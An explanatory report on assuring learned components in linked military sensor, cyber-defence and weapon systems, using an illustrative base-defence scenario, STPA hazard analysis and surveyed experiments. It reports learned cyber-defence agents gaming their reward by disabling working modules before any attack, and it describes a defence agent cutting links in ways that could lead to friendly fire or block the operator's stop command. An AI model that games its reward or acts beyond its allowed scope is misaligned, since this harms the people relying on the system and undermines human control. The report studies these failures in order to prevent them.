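# Assuring machine-learning systems that link cyber, physical and kinetic assets on the battlefield

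## What these systems are and what it means to assure them

Armed forces are joining sensors, uncrewed vehicles, network-defence software and weapons into systems that pass information between machines and act partly on it, under human supervision. Some of the software consists of machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Assuring such a system means gathering enough evidence to justify confidence that it will do what it should and avoid what it must not do under stated conditions. This work draws on safety engineering, computer security and the study of how people use machines. It differs from assuring a factory robot because an adversary is trying to make the system fail, and a failure may kill people whom nobody meant to attack.

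A cyber asset is software or a network that senses, decides or acts on data, such as an agent that defends a military network. A physical asset is a machine that senses or moves in the world without delivering force, such as a ground sensor or surveillance drone. A kinetic asset applies physical force to a target, as an interceptor launcher does. These categories are based on role, so a launcher is a kinetic asset even though it contains software, and a camera drone becomes one when it carries a warhead.

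### The base-defence example

Consider a small base that has to protect itself against attack drones. The base is invented, and every number about it is illustrative.

| Part | Kind | What it does | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ground sensor posts | Physical | Listen and watch for aircraft around the perimeter | A model that labels sounds and images |
| Two surveillance drones | Physical | Look more closely at whatever a post has detected | A model that labels camera images |
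| Network-defence agent | Cyber | Watches traffic on the base network and cuts off devices that appear compromised | A model that chooses the response |
| Interceptor launcher | Kinetic | Fires a small interceptor at an aircraft | None: handwritten rules aim and fire |
| One operator | Person | Chooses targets and can stop the launcher | None |

An attack drone approaches at 40 metres a second. Post 3 picks up its sound at 2 kilometres, and the launcher has to fire before the drone comes within 800 metres, so the whole system has (2,000 − 800) / 40 = 30 seconds. In the first second, the model in the post labels the sound "attack drone" and the post sends a message to the base computer. The network-defence agent has to let the message through. The computer, which runs ordinary handwritten software, turns the camera of the nearer surveillance drone towards the sound, which takes 12 seconds.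 In the next 2 seconds, the surveillance drone's model labels the image and the computer merges the two labels into a track. The track appears on the operator's screen as a moving point with a label and a score beside it. The operator has 15 seconds left to choose the track as a target or leave it alone. If she chooses it, the launcher fires.

One decision has now gone from a sensor through the network to a drone, back through the network to a person, and on to a weapon. The operator has seen only the outputs of two models that processed a sound and an image, not the aircraft itself, and the network agent's model had already determined whether the sound would reach her.

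The launcher also has a saturation mode for attacks by many drones at once. When the operator switches this mode on, the launcher picks its own targets from the high-scoring tracks. She can stop the launcher but does not approve each shot.

### Learned components

To build the model in a sensor post, developers collect recordings, perhaps 50,000, and people label each one as an attack drone, a friendly drone, a bird or something else. The model is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the model's first answers are random too. A training program feeds in a recording, compares the output with the label, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, let x be a recording, y its label, and f_θ(x) the output of the formula with parameters θ. Training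 searches for values of θ that make the average of L(f_θ(x), y) over all the recordings small, where L measures how wrong an answer is.

Inference is the use of the finished formula. The formula takes in a new sound and produces a score for each label, perhaps 0.8 for "attack drone", while its parameters stay fixed. A score of 0.8 often does not mean that the model is right eight times in ten.

The network-defence agent learned differently, through reinforcement learning. Its developers let it act in a simulated network and rewarded or penalised the results. An intruder will look for situations the agent has no prior knowledge of, and Purdue University's *Assured autonomy* (2023), an article by university and Army researchers, acknowledges that the method struggles in them.

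Most models are static, meaning they learn from a fixed body of data and then stop. Others keep learning from new data after deployment. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that this complicates certification, because developers can test a static model against known scenarios before anyone relies on it, but an adaptive model's test results may no longer hold once the model has changed in response to conditions the test did not include. The models on the base are static, but engineers retrain them every few months on new recordings from the posts, so the same problem arises with each update, at a time the engineers choose.

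Even a static model is hard to check, unlike a handwritten rule. The launcher, for example, has a rule that blocks firing when it points within ten degrees of the barracks. An engineer can read the rule, a tester can try every angle, and if the launcher breaks the rule, somebody can find the faulty line. Nobody can write a similar rule for telling an attack drone from a large bird at dusk, which is the main reason to train a model. The developers can state an overall requirement, such as missing no more than one attack drone in a hundred, but no document gives the right output for each possible image and explains why it is right. They rely instead on labelled examples, which leave out every case that nobody recorded.

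Reading a model's parameters seldom helps, since no single number corresponds to "wing" or "rotor". A correct answer on one image also doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a slightly different one. Engineers therefore rely mostly on sampling, which means running the model on many labelled recordings and counting its mistakes. Two hundred errors in 10,000 summer recordings suggest an error rate of about 2 per cent on similar recordings, but provide little evidence about how the model will perform in fog or when a drone has a new propeller. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift, and on a battlefield the enemy has a strong incentive to cause it.

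### Assurance, verification and validation

"Assured autonomy" has no commonly accepted definition, as the Purdue University researchers note at the start of their article. They describe what an autonomous system consists of but give no test for whether one is assured. The closest they come is a comparison to control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, whose methods keep a system within expected bounds even when disturbances occur and some of its properties are uncertain.

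A crew that has watched the launcher hit forty practice targets will probably trust it, but justified confidence requires more, and an assessor will want to know what the targets were, who chose them and what the weather was like. An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims to evidence. For the base, a claim such as "the launcher will not fire at friendly aircraft under the stated conditions" would rest on narrower claims about the labelling models, the launcher's handwritten rules and the operator's ability to stop a shot. Each of those would rest on test records or analysis that someone else can inspect.

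The most important thing to avoid is an unintended engagement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on such weapons, which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09, defines this as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A launcher that never fires causes no unintended engagements but leaves the base undefended, so the directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing them to acceptable levels while the system still does its job. The glossary does not specify what level is acceptable.

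"Failure" is equally broad there, covering human error, jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and supply-chain tampering as well as coding errors and broken parts. If an enemy decoy fools the posts, that counts as a system failure, and the builders cannot dismiss it as bad luck.

Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, and validating it means checking that the specification fits the real use. Suppose the specification for the posts calls for detecting 95 per cent of four-rotor drones in a reference set of recordings. A test team that runs the model on the recordings and gets 96 per cent has verified it. If the enemy flies fixed-wing drones, the model still fails validation. The Department of Defense requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software but defines neither term in the directive, so whoever writes the test plan must largely decide what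 they mean. Validation is a larger share of the work for learned components. When a specification amounts to a data set and a target score, a team can check compliance in an afternoon, but it is harder to judge how closely the data set resembles conditions in the war.

Answering that question requires operating conditions, which are the stated limits of place, weather, targets, communications and enemy action within which the assurance holds. The base might set them as follows.

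- Place and weather: one named site on flat ground, visibility of at least 2 kilometres, wind below 12 metres a second.
- Targets: drones of 2 to 25 kilograms, no more than five at a time.
- Communications: at least four of the six posts in contact with the base computer.
- Enemy action: jamming on one radio band, and control of at most one post.

The assurance case does not cover the system outside these limits, so someone or something has to notice when the system leaves them. Similarly, the US Department of Defense's ethical principle of reliability for military AI requires capabilities to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested and assured within those uses throughout their life.

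Limits of this kind have served self-driving cars well. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that the driverless-taxi company Waymo gathered millions of miles of driving data, tested under human oversight, and still operates only in limited, carefully mapped areas. Autonomous weapons have had no comparable preparation. A taxi company can also choose its cities, whereas the last two items on the base's list depend largely on what the enemy does.

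### When a weapon counts as autonomous

Autonomy and machine learning are separate properties. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that not every autonomous weapon relies on AI; a gun that fires at any fast-moving object its radar detects can run on handwritten rules. A system can also contain a dozen learned models and still leave every targeting decision to a person.

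The Department of Defense directive classifies weapon systems by whether the operator or the machine selects the targets, and its approval rules depend on the category. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous system is one designed to let the operator step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The machine may still find, track, identify and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. A "specific target group" must be a particular group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft. An operator who tells a launcher to shoot down every aircraft of a certain model has not selected a target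 in the directive's sense, because the instruction describes a class of aircraft.

The base's launcher is therefore semi-autonomous in its ordinary mode and autonomous under supervision in saturation mode. The category is a weaker guide to risk than one might expect. In the ordinary mode the operator selects every target, but she has 15 seconds to choose from tracks that learned models have found and labelled. If a label is wrong, her choice will often be wrong too, even though the launcher still counts as semi-autonomous.

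The directive also covers only part of the system. It does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems. The network-defence agent, the surveillance drones and the sensor posts therefore fall outside it when taken on their own, although together they determine which targets are available to the launcher. An assurance case limited to what the directive covers would leave out every learned component on the base.

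The wording dates from January 2023 and may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue an update. Senator Gallego (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June. He wrote a week later to ask what would offset the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. Anyone whose case depends on these definitions will need to check which version is in force.

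No binding international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system exists, but states have moved closer to one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), provisional wording from the treaty's group of government experts, describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still fits this description if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report included a set of elements for an instrument but left its legal nature open. In November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it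 should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported. For now, allies may define the term differently, so an assurance case they will share is more useful if it states who selects the target, who can stop the shot and how long they have to do so.

### What is in the field in 2026

In most of the weapons that public reporting describes, a person chooses the target and the machine does much of the rest. Ukraine uses one such drone, the Bumblebee, supplied by companies led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Once a person has selected the target, it can complete the attack by itself, including the final strike. Under American definitions, that makes it semi-autonomous. Transformer also reported in March that such weapons have short battery lives and hit less accurately than skilled human pilots,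 and that none was yet fully autonomous.

Reports from the summer put that last judgement in doubt. In June a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claimed that ten drones had used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers after losing their communications link. Homeland Security News Wire reports this on his word alone. The evidence is better for a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Investigators recovered an Nvidia computer from the wreckage, with software that appeared to pick targets by visual recognition. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, human operators directed the drone towards the station and the drone then selected a specific object, probably propane tanks. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the drone apparently had no antenna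 for contact with an operator, and that Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded it was fully autonomous. The accounts differ on how much a person did, but in both the drone chose what to hit. That conclusion is still inferred from wreckage, which is better evidence of the drone's capabilities than of how it behaved in this attack.

American officials describe their own practice more cautiously. In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also said that targeting doctrine revised in April anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The Pentagon also announced that month that it was building a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, which is about as close as its public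 statements come to the linked systems discussed here.

Larger plans followed on 30 September, when a memorandum created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists autonomous fires, combat vehicles and reconnaissance among the things the Army wants to field faster, by fiscal 2028. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command was still taking shape in December, when the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for it. These are only plans so far, but they suggest how soon assessors may have such cases to review.

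### Where the question took its present form

The US Army Research Laboratory did much to shape how the problem of assuring the whole network, not just one weapon on it, is now understood. In October 2017 the laboratory granted $25 million for the first five years of a research alliance on the Internet of Battlefield Things, its name for sensors, vehicles and other devices that organise themselves around a mission. The alliance, led by the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, had an agenda that included security and dependability on networks the Army might not own or trust, including civilian and enemy networks.

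SCRAMBLE, a project of Purdue and Princeton universities, narrowed the question to the learned components. Purdue's *Research to bring more secure software for autonomous battlefield operations* (2020) announced up to $3.7 million in Army Research Laboratory funding for the project over five years. In the project's abstract, *SCRAMBLE*, Bagchi, Chaterji and colleagues foresaw autonomous operations among "cyber, physical, and kinetic assets" and distinguished two ways in which an enemy could interfere. The enemy may control some of the computers that run the algorithms, as when a captured post on the base sends invented detections. It may also feed false data to computers it does not control, for example by playing drone noise through a loudspeaker near an intact post.

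The team promised probabilistic guarantees on security and latency against attackers of a stated strength, instead of a separate patch for each attack. For the base, one such guarantee might be that if the enemy controls at most one of the six posts, the merged label is correct with probability 0.99 and arrives within 15 seconds. Because this claim specifies the attacker, the error rate and the deadline, an assessor can test it and may find it false.

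The project had three aims. A group under Prateek Mittal at Princeton would develop learning algorithms that still work when data are uncertain, incomplete or maliciously altered. David Inouye at Purdue would lead work on interpretable algorithms, so that a soldier whose system suddenly performs worse can judge whether the weather has changed or somebody has broken into the system. Saurabh Bagchi and Mung Chiang, also at Purdue, would work on secure distributed execution, because the algorithms would be split across a drone, a tank and a soldier's backpack, which differ greatly in computing power. Army researchers were to test the prototype on the laboratory's autonomous battlefield test bed to see whether the algorithms were feasible to deploy and whether they overloaded their users.

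Three years into the project, the Purdue University article described four lines of work.

- Mission planning by reinforcement learning that takes enemy attack and deception into account.
- Decentralised learning that tolerates poisoning, the corruption of the data or model updates from which a system learns.
- Privacy in federated learning, an arrangement in which devices train a shared model and send a server their updates while keeping their raw data. The team had shown that a server can still extract private data, even with a protocol that combines the updates securely.
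- Compression of models so that they fit on small robots and drones, with probabilistic guarantees on accuracy and speed.

Interpretable output, one of the original aims, is absent from that list. The article is only an overview, so the omission does not show that work on it had stopped. The article also contains no measurements from the Army test bed, so it is weak evidence that the software works in the field. It is more useful for its account of the remaining work, in which Bagchi and his Army co-authors included techniques that compose, meaning that engineers could reason from assured components to an assured system.

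## Tracing how a failure spreads from one asset to another

It is hard to assure a system by assuring its components, because a system can cause an accident while every component works as designed. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Its software kept the braking devices off until the sensors showed that the aircraft was on the ground, with 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and the wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the water. According to Thomas (2018), a safety researcher at MIT, the wheel brakes stayed off for 4 seconds and the reverse thrust for 9, by which time the aircraft had used 1,525 metres of the 2,800-metre runway. Two people died, although the software had worked as designed. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

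The *STPA Primer*, an introduction to the hazard analysis used below, calls this type of accident a component interaction accident, because it arises from the way components interact rather than from the failure of one. On a battlefield network, such interactions can run from software to a vehicle to a weapon. To find them, an assessor needs a precise statement of the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and then an analysis that covers all the assets together.

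### Operating conditions that someone can check

The operating conditions listed earlier for the base are a reasonable start, but a watch officer could not apply them as written. "Visibility of at least 2 kilometres" leaves open who measures it, where, how often, and what to do at 1.9 kilometres. A checkable condition needs a quantity, a source for that quantity, a limit and an action. The base's list might be revised as follows, with illustrative numbers.

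| Condition | How the base checks it | What happens outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of at least 2 km | Meters at posts 1 and 4, every minute; the lower reading counts | Saturation mode locks off |
| Wind below 12 m/s | Strongest gust at the mast in the last ten minutes | Surveillance drones land; saturation mode locks off |
| No more than five attack drones | Count of tracks labelled "attack drone" | The screen warns that nobody has tested the system at this load |
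| At least four posts in contact | Each post sends a signal every second; three seconds of silence counts as lost | Saturation mode locks off and the operator calls for lookouts |
| Enemy controls at most one post | No direct check; weekly inspection of seals and software | The commander accepts the assumption in writing |

Two rows are weaker than they look. The count of attack drones comes from the same models whose workload it is supposed to limit, so if eight drones arrive and the models miss three, the count is five, which is within the limit. No instrument can measure how many posts an enemy controls, so the last row is an assumption and the document should label it as one.

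When each limit is listed separately, readers also can't tell which combinations of conditions were tested. Visibility of 2.1 kilometres, a wind of 11 metres a second and five drones at dusk are each within the limits in the table, but the testers may never have tried them together. A list of the combinations they did try should appear beside the limits.

The US Navy offers a precedent for making such a document part of the crew's work. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes the doctrine review board that meets before each deployment of a ship with the Aegis combat system. The board, made up of officers and senior enlisted crew, goes through the coming mission and prepares packages of automated behaviour for the captain to activate. The base could hold a similar review whenever it moves, the enemy changes drones, or engineers install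 a retrained model.

### Hazard analysis with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts start from the losses people want to avoid and work out which commands, given or withheld by people or machines, could cause them, whereas older techniques tend to start from a component and trace what follows if it breaks. The causes STPA covers therefore include flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems, as well as software and human error (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*). Nancy Leveson, who developed the underlying theory, analyses a friendly-fire accident in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), so the approach has already been applied to weapons. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and Thomas, sets out the method in four steps.

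The analysis begins with losses and hazards. For the base, the losses might be death or injury of people who were not intended targets (L1), death or damage on the base from an attack (L2), and the loss of a friendly aircraft (L3). A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. It must describe the whole system and something its designers can influence, so "classifier error" is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. This example needs only two hazards.

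- H1: the base directs force at an aircraft that is not attacking (L1, L3).
- H2: an attack drone comes within 800 metres before the launcher has fired (L2).

Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the base must not direct force at an aircraft that is not attacking". Reducing one of the two hazards can increase the other. For example, switching off the launcher removes H1 but makes H2 certain in any attack.

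Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Every controller has a process model, which is its current estimate of the state of what it controls. On the base, the operator commands the launcher using the tracks on her screen. The base computer points the cameras and records every track. The network-defence agent cuts and restores links.

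The *Handbook* notes that drawing the diagram can be enough to reveal a controller that lacks the feedback it needs. In this case, the diagram shows that the agent receives statistics about network traffic but no information about which aircraft are flying. The base computer's picture of friendly aircraft depends on links that the agent can cut, and the agent does not notify the computer when it cuts one.

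The analyst then takes each command and looks for ways in which it could be unsafe. There are four.

| Kind | Agent cuts a link | Operator runs saturation mode |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A captured post stays connected while it sends invented detections (H1, H2) | More drones arrive than she can approve one by one (H2) |
| Given when unsafe | The link carries identification for a friendly aircraft in the air (H1) | A friendly aircraft without current identification is within range (H1) |
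| Given at the wrong time | The cut comes after false detections have already produced a track (H1) | She switches it on after the first attackers have passed 800 metres (H2) |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The link stays down after engineers have cleared the device (H1, H2) | It stays on after the last attacker has gone (H1) |

Every entry needs a context, because engineers would never have included a command that was always dangerous. The context has to be the true state of the world, not what the controller believes, because a false belief is one of the causes the analyst looks for next. Leveson and Thomas claim that the four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete, but that covers only the table's rows, and analysts still have to think of the contexts in the cells.

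In the last step, the analyst works backwards from an unsafe command to its possible causes. The controller may have failed, its decision rule may be flawed, another controller may have sent it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong because feedback was false, late, misread or absent. The analyst also looks for safe commands that never take effect. To cover security, the analyst asks at each point how an adversary could cause the same thing by injecting, altering or blocking a signal. This step depends most on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) presents a revised procedure for it, which Thomas says has been in testing for eight years.

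### One cut radio link

In one cell, the agent cuts a link that carries friendly identification. Each surveillance drone has a radio link that carries its commands, its camera labels and, once a second, its position and an identification code. The base computer marks the matching track as friendly. The mark lapses 10 seconds after the last report, so that an old mark cannot protect an attack drone. The numbers are again illustrative.

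- At 0 seconds, Drone 1 is 2,600 metres out and low on battery. It turns for home and sends its stored images in one burst. The burst resembles data theft, and the agent cuts the link. Drone 1 switches to its lost-link behaviour and flies straight home, low, at 30 metres a second.
- At 10 seconds, the track record goes stale and the friendly mark lapses.
- At 20 seconds, Drone 1 is 2,000 metres away and Post 3 picks up its sound. The post's model outputs "attack drone" with a score of 0.8. Nearly all the friendly drones in its training recordings flew high and slowly.
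- At 35 seconds, Drone 2's camera model has labelled a low, head-on silhouette, and the computer has merged the two labels into a track at 1,550 metres, "attack drone", 0.85. The launcher's rules put a recommendation to fire on the screen.
- At 60 seconds, Drone 1 will cross the 800-metre line.

The operator has 25 seconds, ten more than she would have with the faster attack drone. The extra time helps little, because her screen shows what it would show in a real attack. She may also have good reason to trust it, because she has seen it be right many times. Feldman and colleagues cite trust in the system as a contributing factor in Patriot missiles' destruction of friendly aircraft in Iraq. In saturation mode, the launcher would fire without her approval.

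The weather was clear, all six posts were in communication and no enemy was involved, so the base was within its operating conditions throughout. Each part also met its own specification.

| Part | Specification (illustrative) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Network-defence agent | Cut a link within 2 seconds if its traffic resembles data theft; no more than one false alarm a week | It cut the link in 1 second, the first false alarm that week |
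| Surveillance drone | Return by the shortest route if the link is lost | It did |
| Base computer | Drop a friendly mark after 10 seconds without a report | It did |
| Post model | Label no more than 0.5 per cent of friendly drones in the reference recordings as attack drones | It had scored 0.3 per cent |
| Camera model | The same limit, on reference images | It had scored 0.4 per cent |
| Launcher | Never recommend firing at a track with a current friendly mark | The track had none |

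The post model's row shows how a model can score well in testing and still produce a bad result. Suppose that 99.5 per cent of the friendly flights in the reference recordings are ordinary patrols, on which the model is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, and 0.5 per cent are lost-link returns, on which it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. The average error is 0.995 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.4, or about 0.3 per cent, which is low enough to pass. But once the agent has cut a drone's link, that drone's flight home is a lost-link return, so the model's error rate is 40 per cent. Cutting the link also removed the identification that would have overruled the model, so the safeguard was missing when the model was most likely to be wrong.

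### The requirements that were missing

Inverting the unsafe command and following its causes gives requirements that no team had written down.

1. The agent receives a current list of links that carry identification for aircraft in the air. It may block other traffic on those links but needs the operator's consent to cut them.
2. The agent reports every cut to the base computer within one second and names the device.
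3. The computer keeps such an aircraft on record as "friendly, contact lost", with its last position, and the operator's screen shows that status.
4. The launcher neither recommends firing nor fires at a track that could be the lost aircraft, unless the operator confirms the target.
5. Developers test the models on lost-link returns separately and report that error rate by itself.

Some of these requirements have drawbacks. The first gives an intruder a reason to attack the link that carries identification, since identification that arrives over a compromised link may be false. The fourth protects a circle as wide as the lost aircraft could have flown, so its radius is the aircraft's top speed multiplied by the time since its last report. The radius is 1,050 metres after 35 seconds and 3,600 metres after two minutes, when the circle covers most of the sky the launcher defends. An enemy who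 could provoke a cut might then attack inside it. The protection therefore needs a time limit, and choosing one means trading H1 against H2, which is a commander's decision.

STPA cannot resolve that trade-off because it is a worst-case method. It identifies paths to a loss but not how often the system will take them, so the assessor still needs test data to rank the requirements. The operating conditions also need a new row stating that saturation mode locks off unless every friendly aircraft in the air has a working identification link.

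The gap may have lasted until now because the agent's supplier did not know that the base flies drones and the launcher's supplier had never heard of the agent. The American weapons directive would not have forced them to talk, since it does not cover the agent.

### What cyber-defence agents observe and do

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that detects an intrusion and responds without waiting for a person. The argument for using one is that malware can spread faster than an analyst can read an alert, and a vehicle in the field may have no access to an analyst.

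A NATO research group set out an early design for autonomous cyber-defense agents at a workshop in Prague in October 2017. In the group's report, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), Kott, Thomas and colleagues listed what an agent could observe: network traffic, event logs, hardware readings such as temperature and battery level, the internal activity of the operating system, and high-level data about the mission. They called the mission data essential for putting the other measurements in context. The base's agent lacks this mission data.

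In the report, an agent could restrict a device's communications, lock its configuration, stop a program, shut down or disconnect the computer, destroy data, or restore the last state known to be good. To choose among these actions, one proposed design would start with patterns learned in advance and use heavier computation only if no pattern gave a confident answer. It would then ask a human operator, if one was reachable and time allowed. After a short search through likely outcomes, it would end in a fail-safe state. Doing nothing, returning home and self-destruction are each right for some missions and disastrous for others, so somebody has to choose the fail-safe state before deployment.

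On an office network, isolating a computer mostly results in lost work. On the base, it can deprive a weapon of information it depends on, as the cut link did. It can also take away the operator's control of the weapon. If her stop command travels over the network and the agent isolates her console during saturation mode, the launcher keeps picking targets and she cannot stop it.

Restoring a node can also be dangerous, because its last good state may be out of date. For example, if an operator enters a no-fire zone at noon to protect a medical helicopter, restoring the launcher computer to a configuration saved that morning erases the zone. A restored device may also need a new address and new credentials. Until the other devices have these, they cannot communicate with it, just as if the agent had cut it off.

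Kott and colleagues recognized the danger of connecting such agents to weapons and suggested two tiers, with the lethal equipment physically separate and machine learning confined to the non-lethal tier. The base already has a similar arrangement, since its launcher contains no learned component and the agent cannot send it commands. The cut link still led to a recommendation to fire. Separation stops a faulty agent from firing the weapon, but the weapon is useful only if information passes between the tiers, and here that information included the error.

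### Experiments with learned defenders

The closest published experiment to the base is a simulated military convoy in which an automated truck follows a crewed one. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, which Cheah, Stone and colleagues presented in October 2024 with funding from the British defence laboratory Dstl, an attacker took over one module on the lead vehicle's internal network and sent false GPS positions to divert the convoy. Small learned agents sat on the vehicle's modules. Some could isolate a module, block its messages or cut its power, and one could reset the navigation system. In the realistic version of the task, the agents had to block the false messages and then reset the navigation filter. The reset was necessary because the filter rejected positions far from its current estimate, so once the attacker had corrupted that estimate, it also rejected the true position.

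Scoring was based on mission results, with each vehicle earning 5 points for arriving on time with its cargo, 4 for arriving late with its cargo, 2 for arriving without it and 0 for never arriving. Agents working alone to isolate, block or cut power earned the full 5 points in every run. Two agents working together also succeeded, except when the attack came from one of the two GPS modules. The isolating agent then disconnected the distance sensor, the sort of part that keeps a real follower truck from hitting the truck in front, and the score was 0.

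A more instructive result for an assessor is that all the agents learned early in training to block modules at the start, before any attack. This earned the maximum reward because there was no penalty for switching off working equipment. The other agents then learned to do nothing, because nothing was left for them to do. Cheah and colleagues changed the training data and gave the agents more information, and they plan to add a reward for keeping the system available. They also report that often only 1 of 50 sampled training configurations gave good results. The attacker followed a script and the intrusion alerts were simulated, so the experiment gives no evidence about a real detector or an opponent who adapts.

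Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, came closer to real equipment by using software containers to replicate an industrial plant with two water tanks, two operator consoles and an engineering workstation. The defender saw only counts of data packets between parts of the network. Every 30 seconds it could do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one tank's control process, or reset everything. They recorded 40,000 of these periods, about 14 days, to learn what traffic each kind of attack produces. They then trained the defender in a faster simulation, which took about an hour.

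The best version kept a running estimate of how far the attacker had got, using 500 sampled guesses that it updated with each new count. Over 20 test episodes against each of three scripted attackers, it performed nearly as well on the replica as an idealised defender that could see everything. It did somewhat worse on the replica than in the simulation, as the researchers had expected. This is fair evidence that a learned defender can work from poor information on one known plant. Le and Stadler did not test whether the defender would work on other plants or against other attacks, and they state that the work does not yet consider operational safety.

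Their cost function reflects that omission. It assigns 10 points per period to a corrupted tank, 3 to resetting a tank's process and 2 to resetting a computer. Resetting a tank's process therefore lowers the expected total within one period once the chance of corruption exceeds 3 in 10, whatever the tank is doing. The cost of taking action D in state S is c(S) + d(D), so the action cost, d(D), is the same in every state. An agent trained this way on the base would incur the same action cost for cutting a drone's link in flight as on the ground. It needs an action cost d(S, D) that also depends on the state, just as STPA requires a context for every unsafe command.

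Some newer training environments partly account for how a failure spreads. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025), which builds on defence-funded research for military platforms, describes a challenge in which rewards depend on whether users can reach critical services during each phase of a mission. The defenders must also cope with false alarms and missed attacks.

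A varying penalty still only discourages a dangerous action. *BALLAST* (2026), a paper on defending industrial control systems, surveys stronger measures. One is a shield, a filter that checks every proposed action against a formal specification and blocks those that violate it. A shield would suit the first missing requirement on the base well, because an engineer can write and read the rule "do not cut a link on this list". Another method trains the agent to respect limits on average. This is too weak here, because an agent that wrongly cuts one airborne link in a thousand may satisfy the average and still bring down a drone. *BALLAST* also cites a review in which Yin and Varga found that most defensive models ignore the deadline by which a response must take effect to prevent physical damage. In the cut-link case the deadline is 60 seconds, and the defender at the water plant would have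 acted twice in that time.

The evidence remains thin overall. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier work of this kind stopped at simulation and that many of its solutions lack safety guarantees. The plant replica goes beyond simulation, but neither it nor the convoy included a weapon.

### Why guarantees for the parts do not add up

Only the base as a whole can have the property "no unintended engagement". Safety engineers call such a property emergent because it arises from how the parts interact. Feldman and colleagues connect this to the theory of normal accidents, which holds that accidents are nearly inevitable where components are densely connected, tightly coupled and opaque. A network of learned models under time pressure has all three features.

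Interactions between agents on the same network can also cause failures. Suppose the base installs three network-defence agents, each watching two posts and following the rule "never cut off more than one post". An intruder triggers alarms for all three agents. Each cuts off one post, as its rule allows, leaving three of the six posts connected when the operating conditions require at least four. A shared limit would prevent this, but the agents would have to coordinate over the network that is under attack. The five defenders in the 2025 challenge face a similar problem because each can observe only its own segment.

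Kott and colleagues gave another example, in which network gateways learn to slow down when one source suddenly sends more traffic. This is sensible for one gateway, but in an emergency many sources send more traffic at once, so all the gateways slow down together and the network performs worst when people most need it. Testing each device in isolation would not show this, so the researchers called for tests of groups of agents and then of the group in a realistic copy of its surroundings.

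Contract-based design is the main engineering attempt to make guarantees combine. Each component gets a contract with two parts: an assumption A about its surroundings and a guarantee G that it will keep as long as A holds. To combine n components, engineers have to show that

- every assumption A_i follows from the operating conditions and the guarantees of the other components, and
- the guarantees G_1 to G_n together imply the property S that the whole system needs.

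In the base example, the launcher's contract would have to include the assumption that every friendly aircraft within range carries a current mark. The engineers would then look for a component that guarantees this. The check would fail before anyone flew a drone, because the drone sends its code only while the link is up and the agent is not guaranteed to keep it up.

Contracts can also divide a time limit among the parts of a system. If the post, the camera and the computer guarantee to finish within 1, 12 and 2 seconds, the track arrives within 15 seconds, and a supplier who wants 14 seconds for the camera has to save 2 seconds elsewhere. When engineers retrain a model, they can test the new version against the old contract instead of reviewing the whole assurance case again, provided the contract covers everything the other parts relied on.

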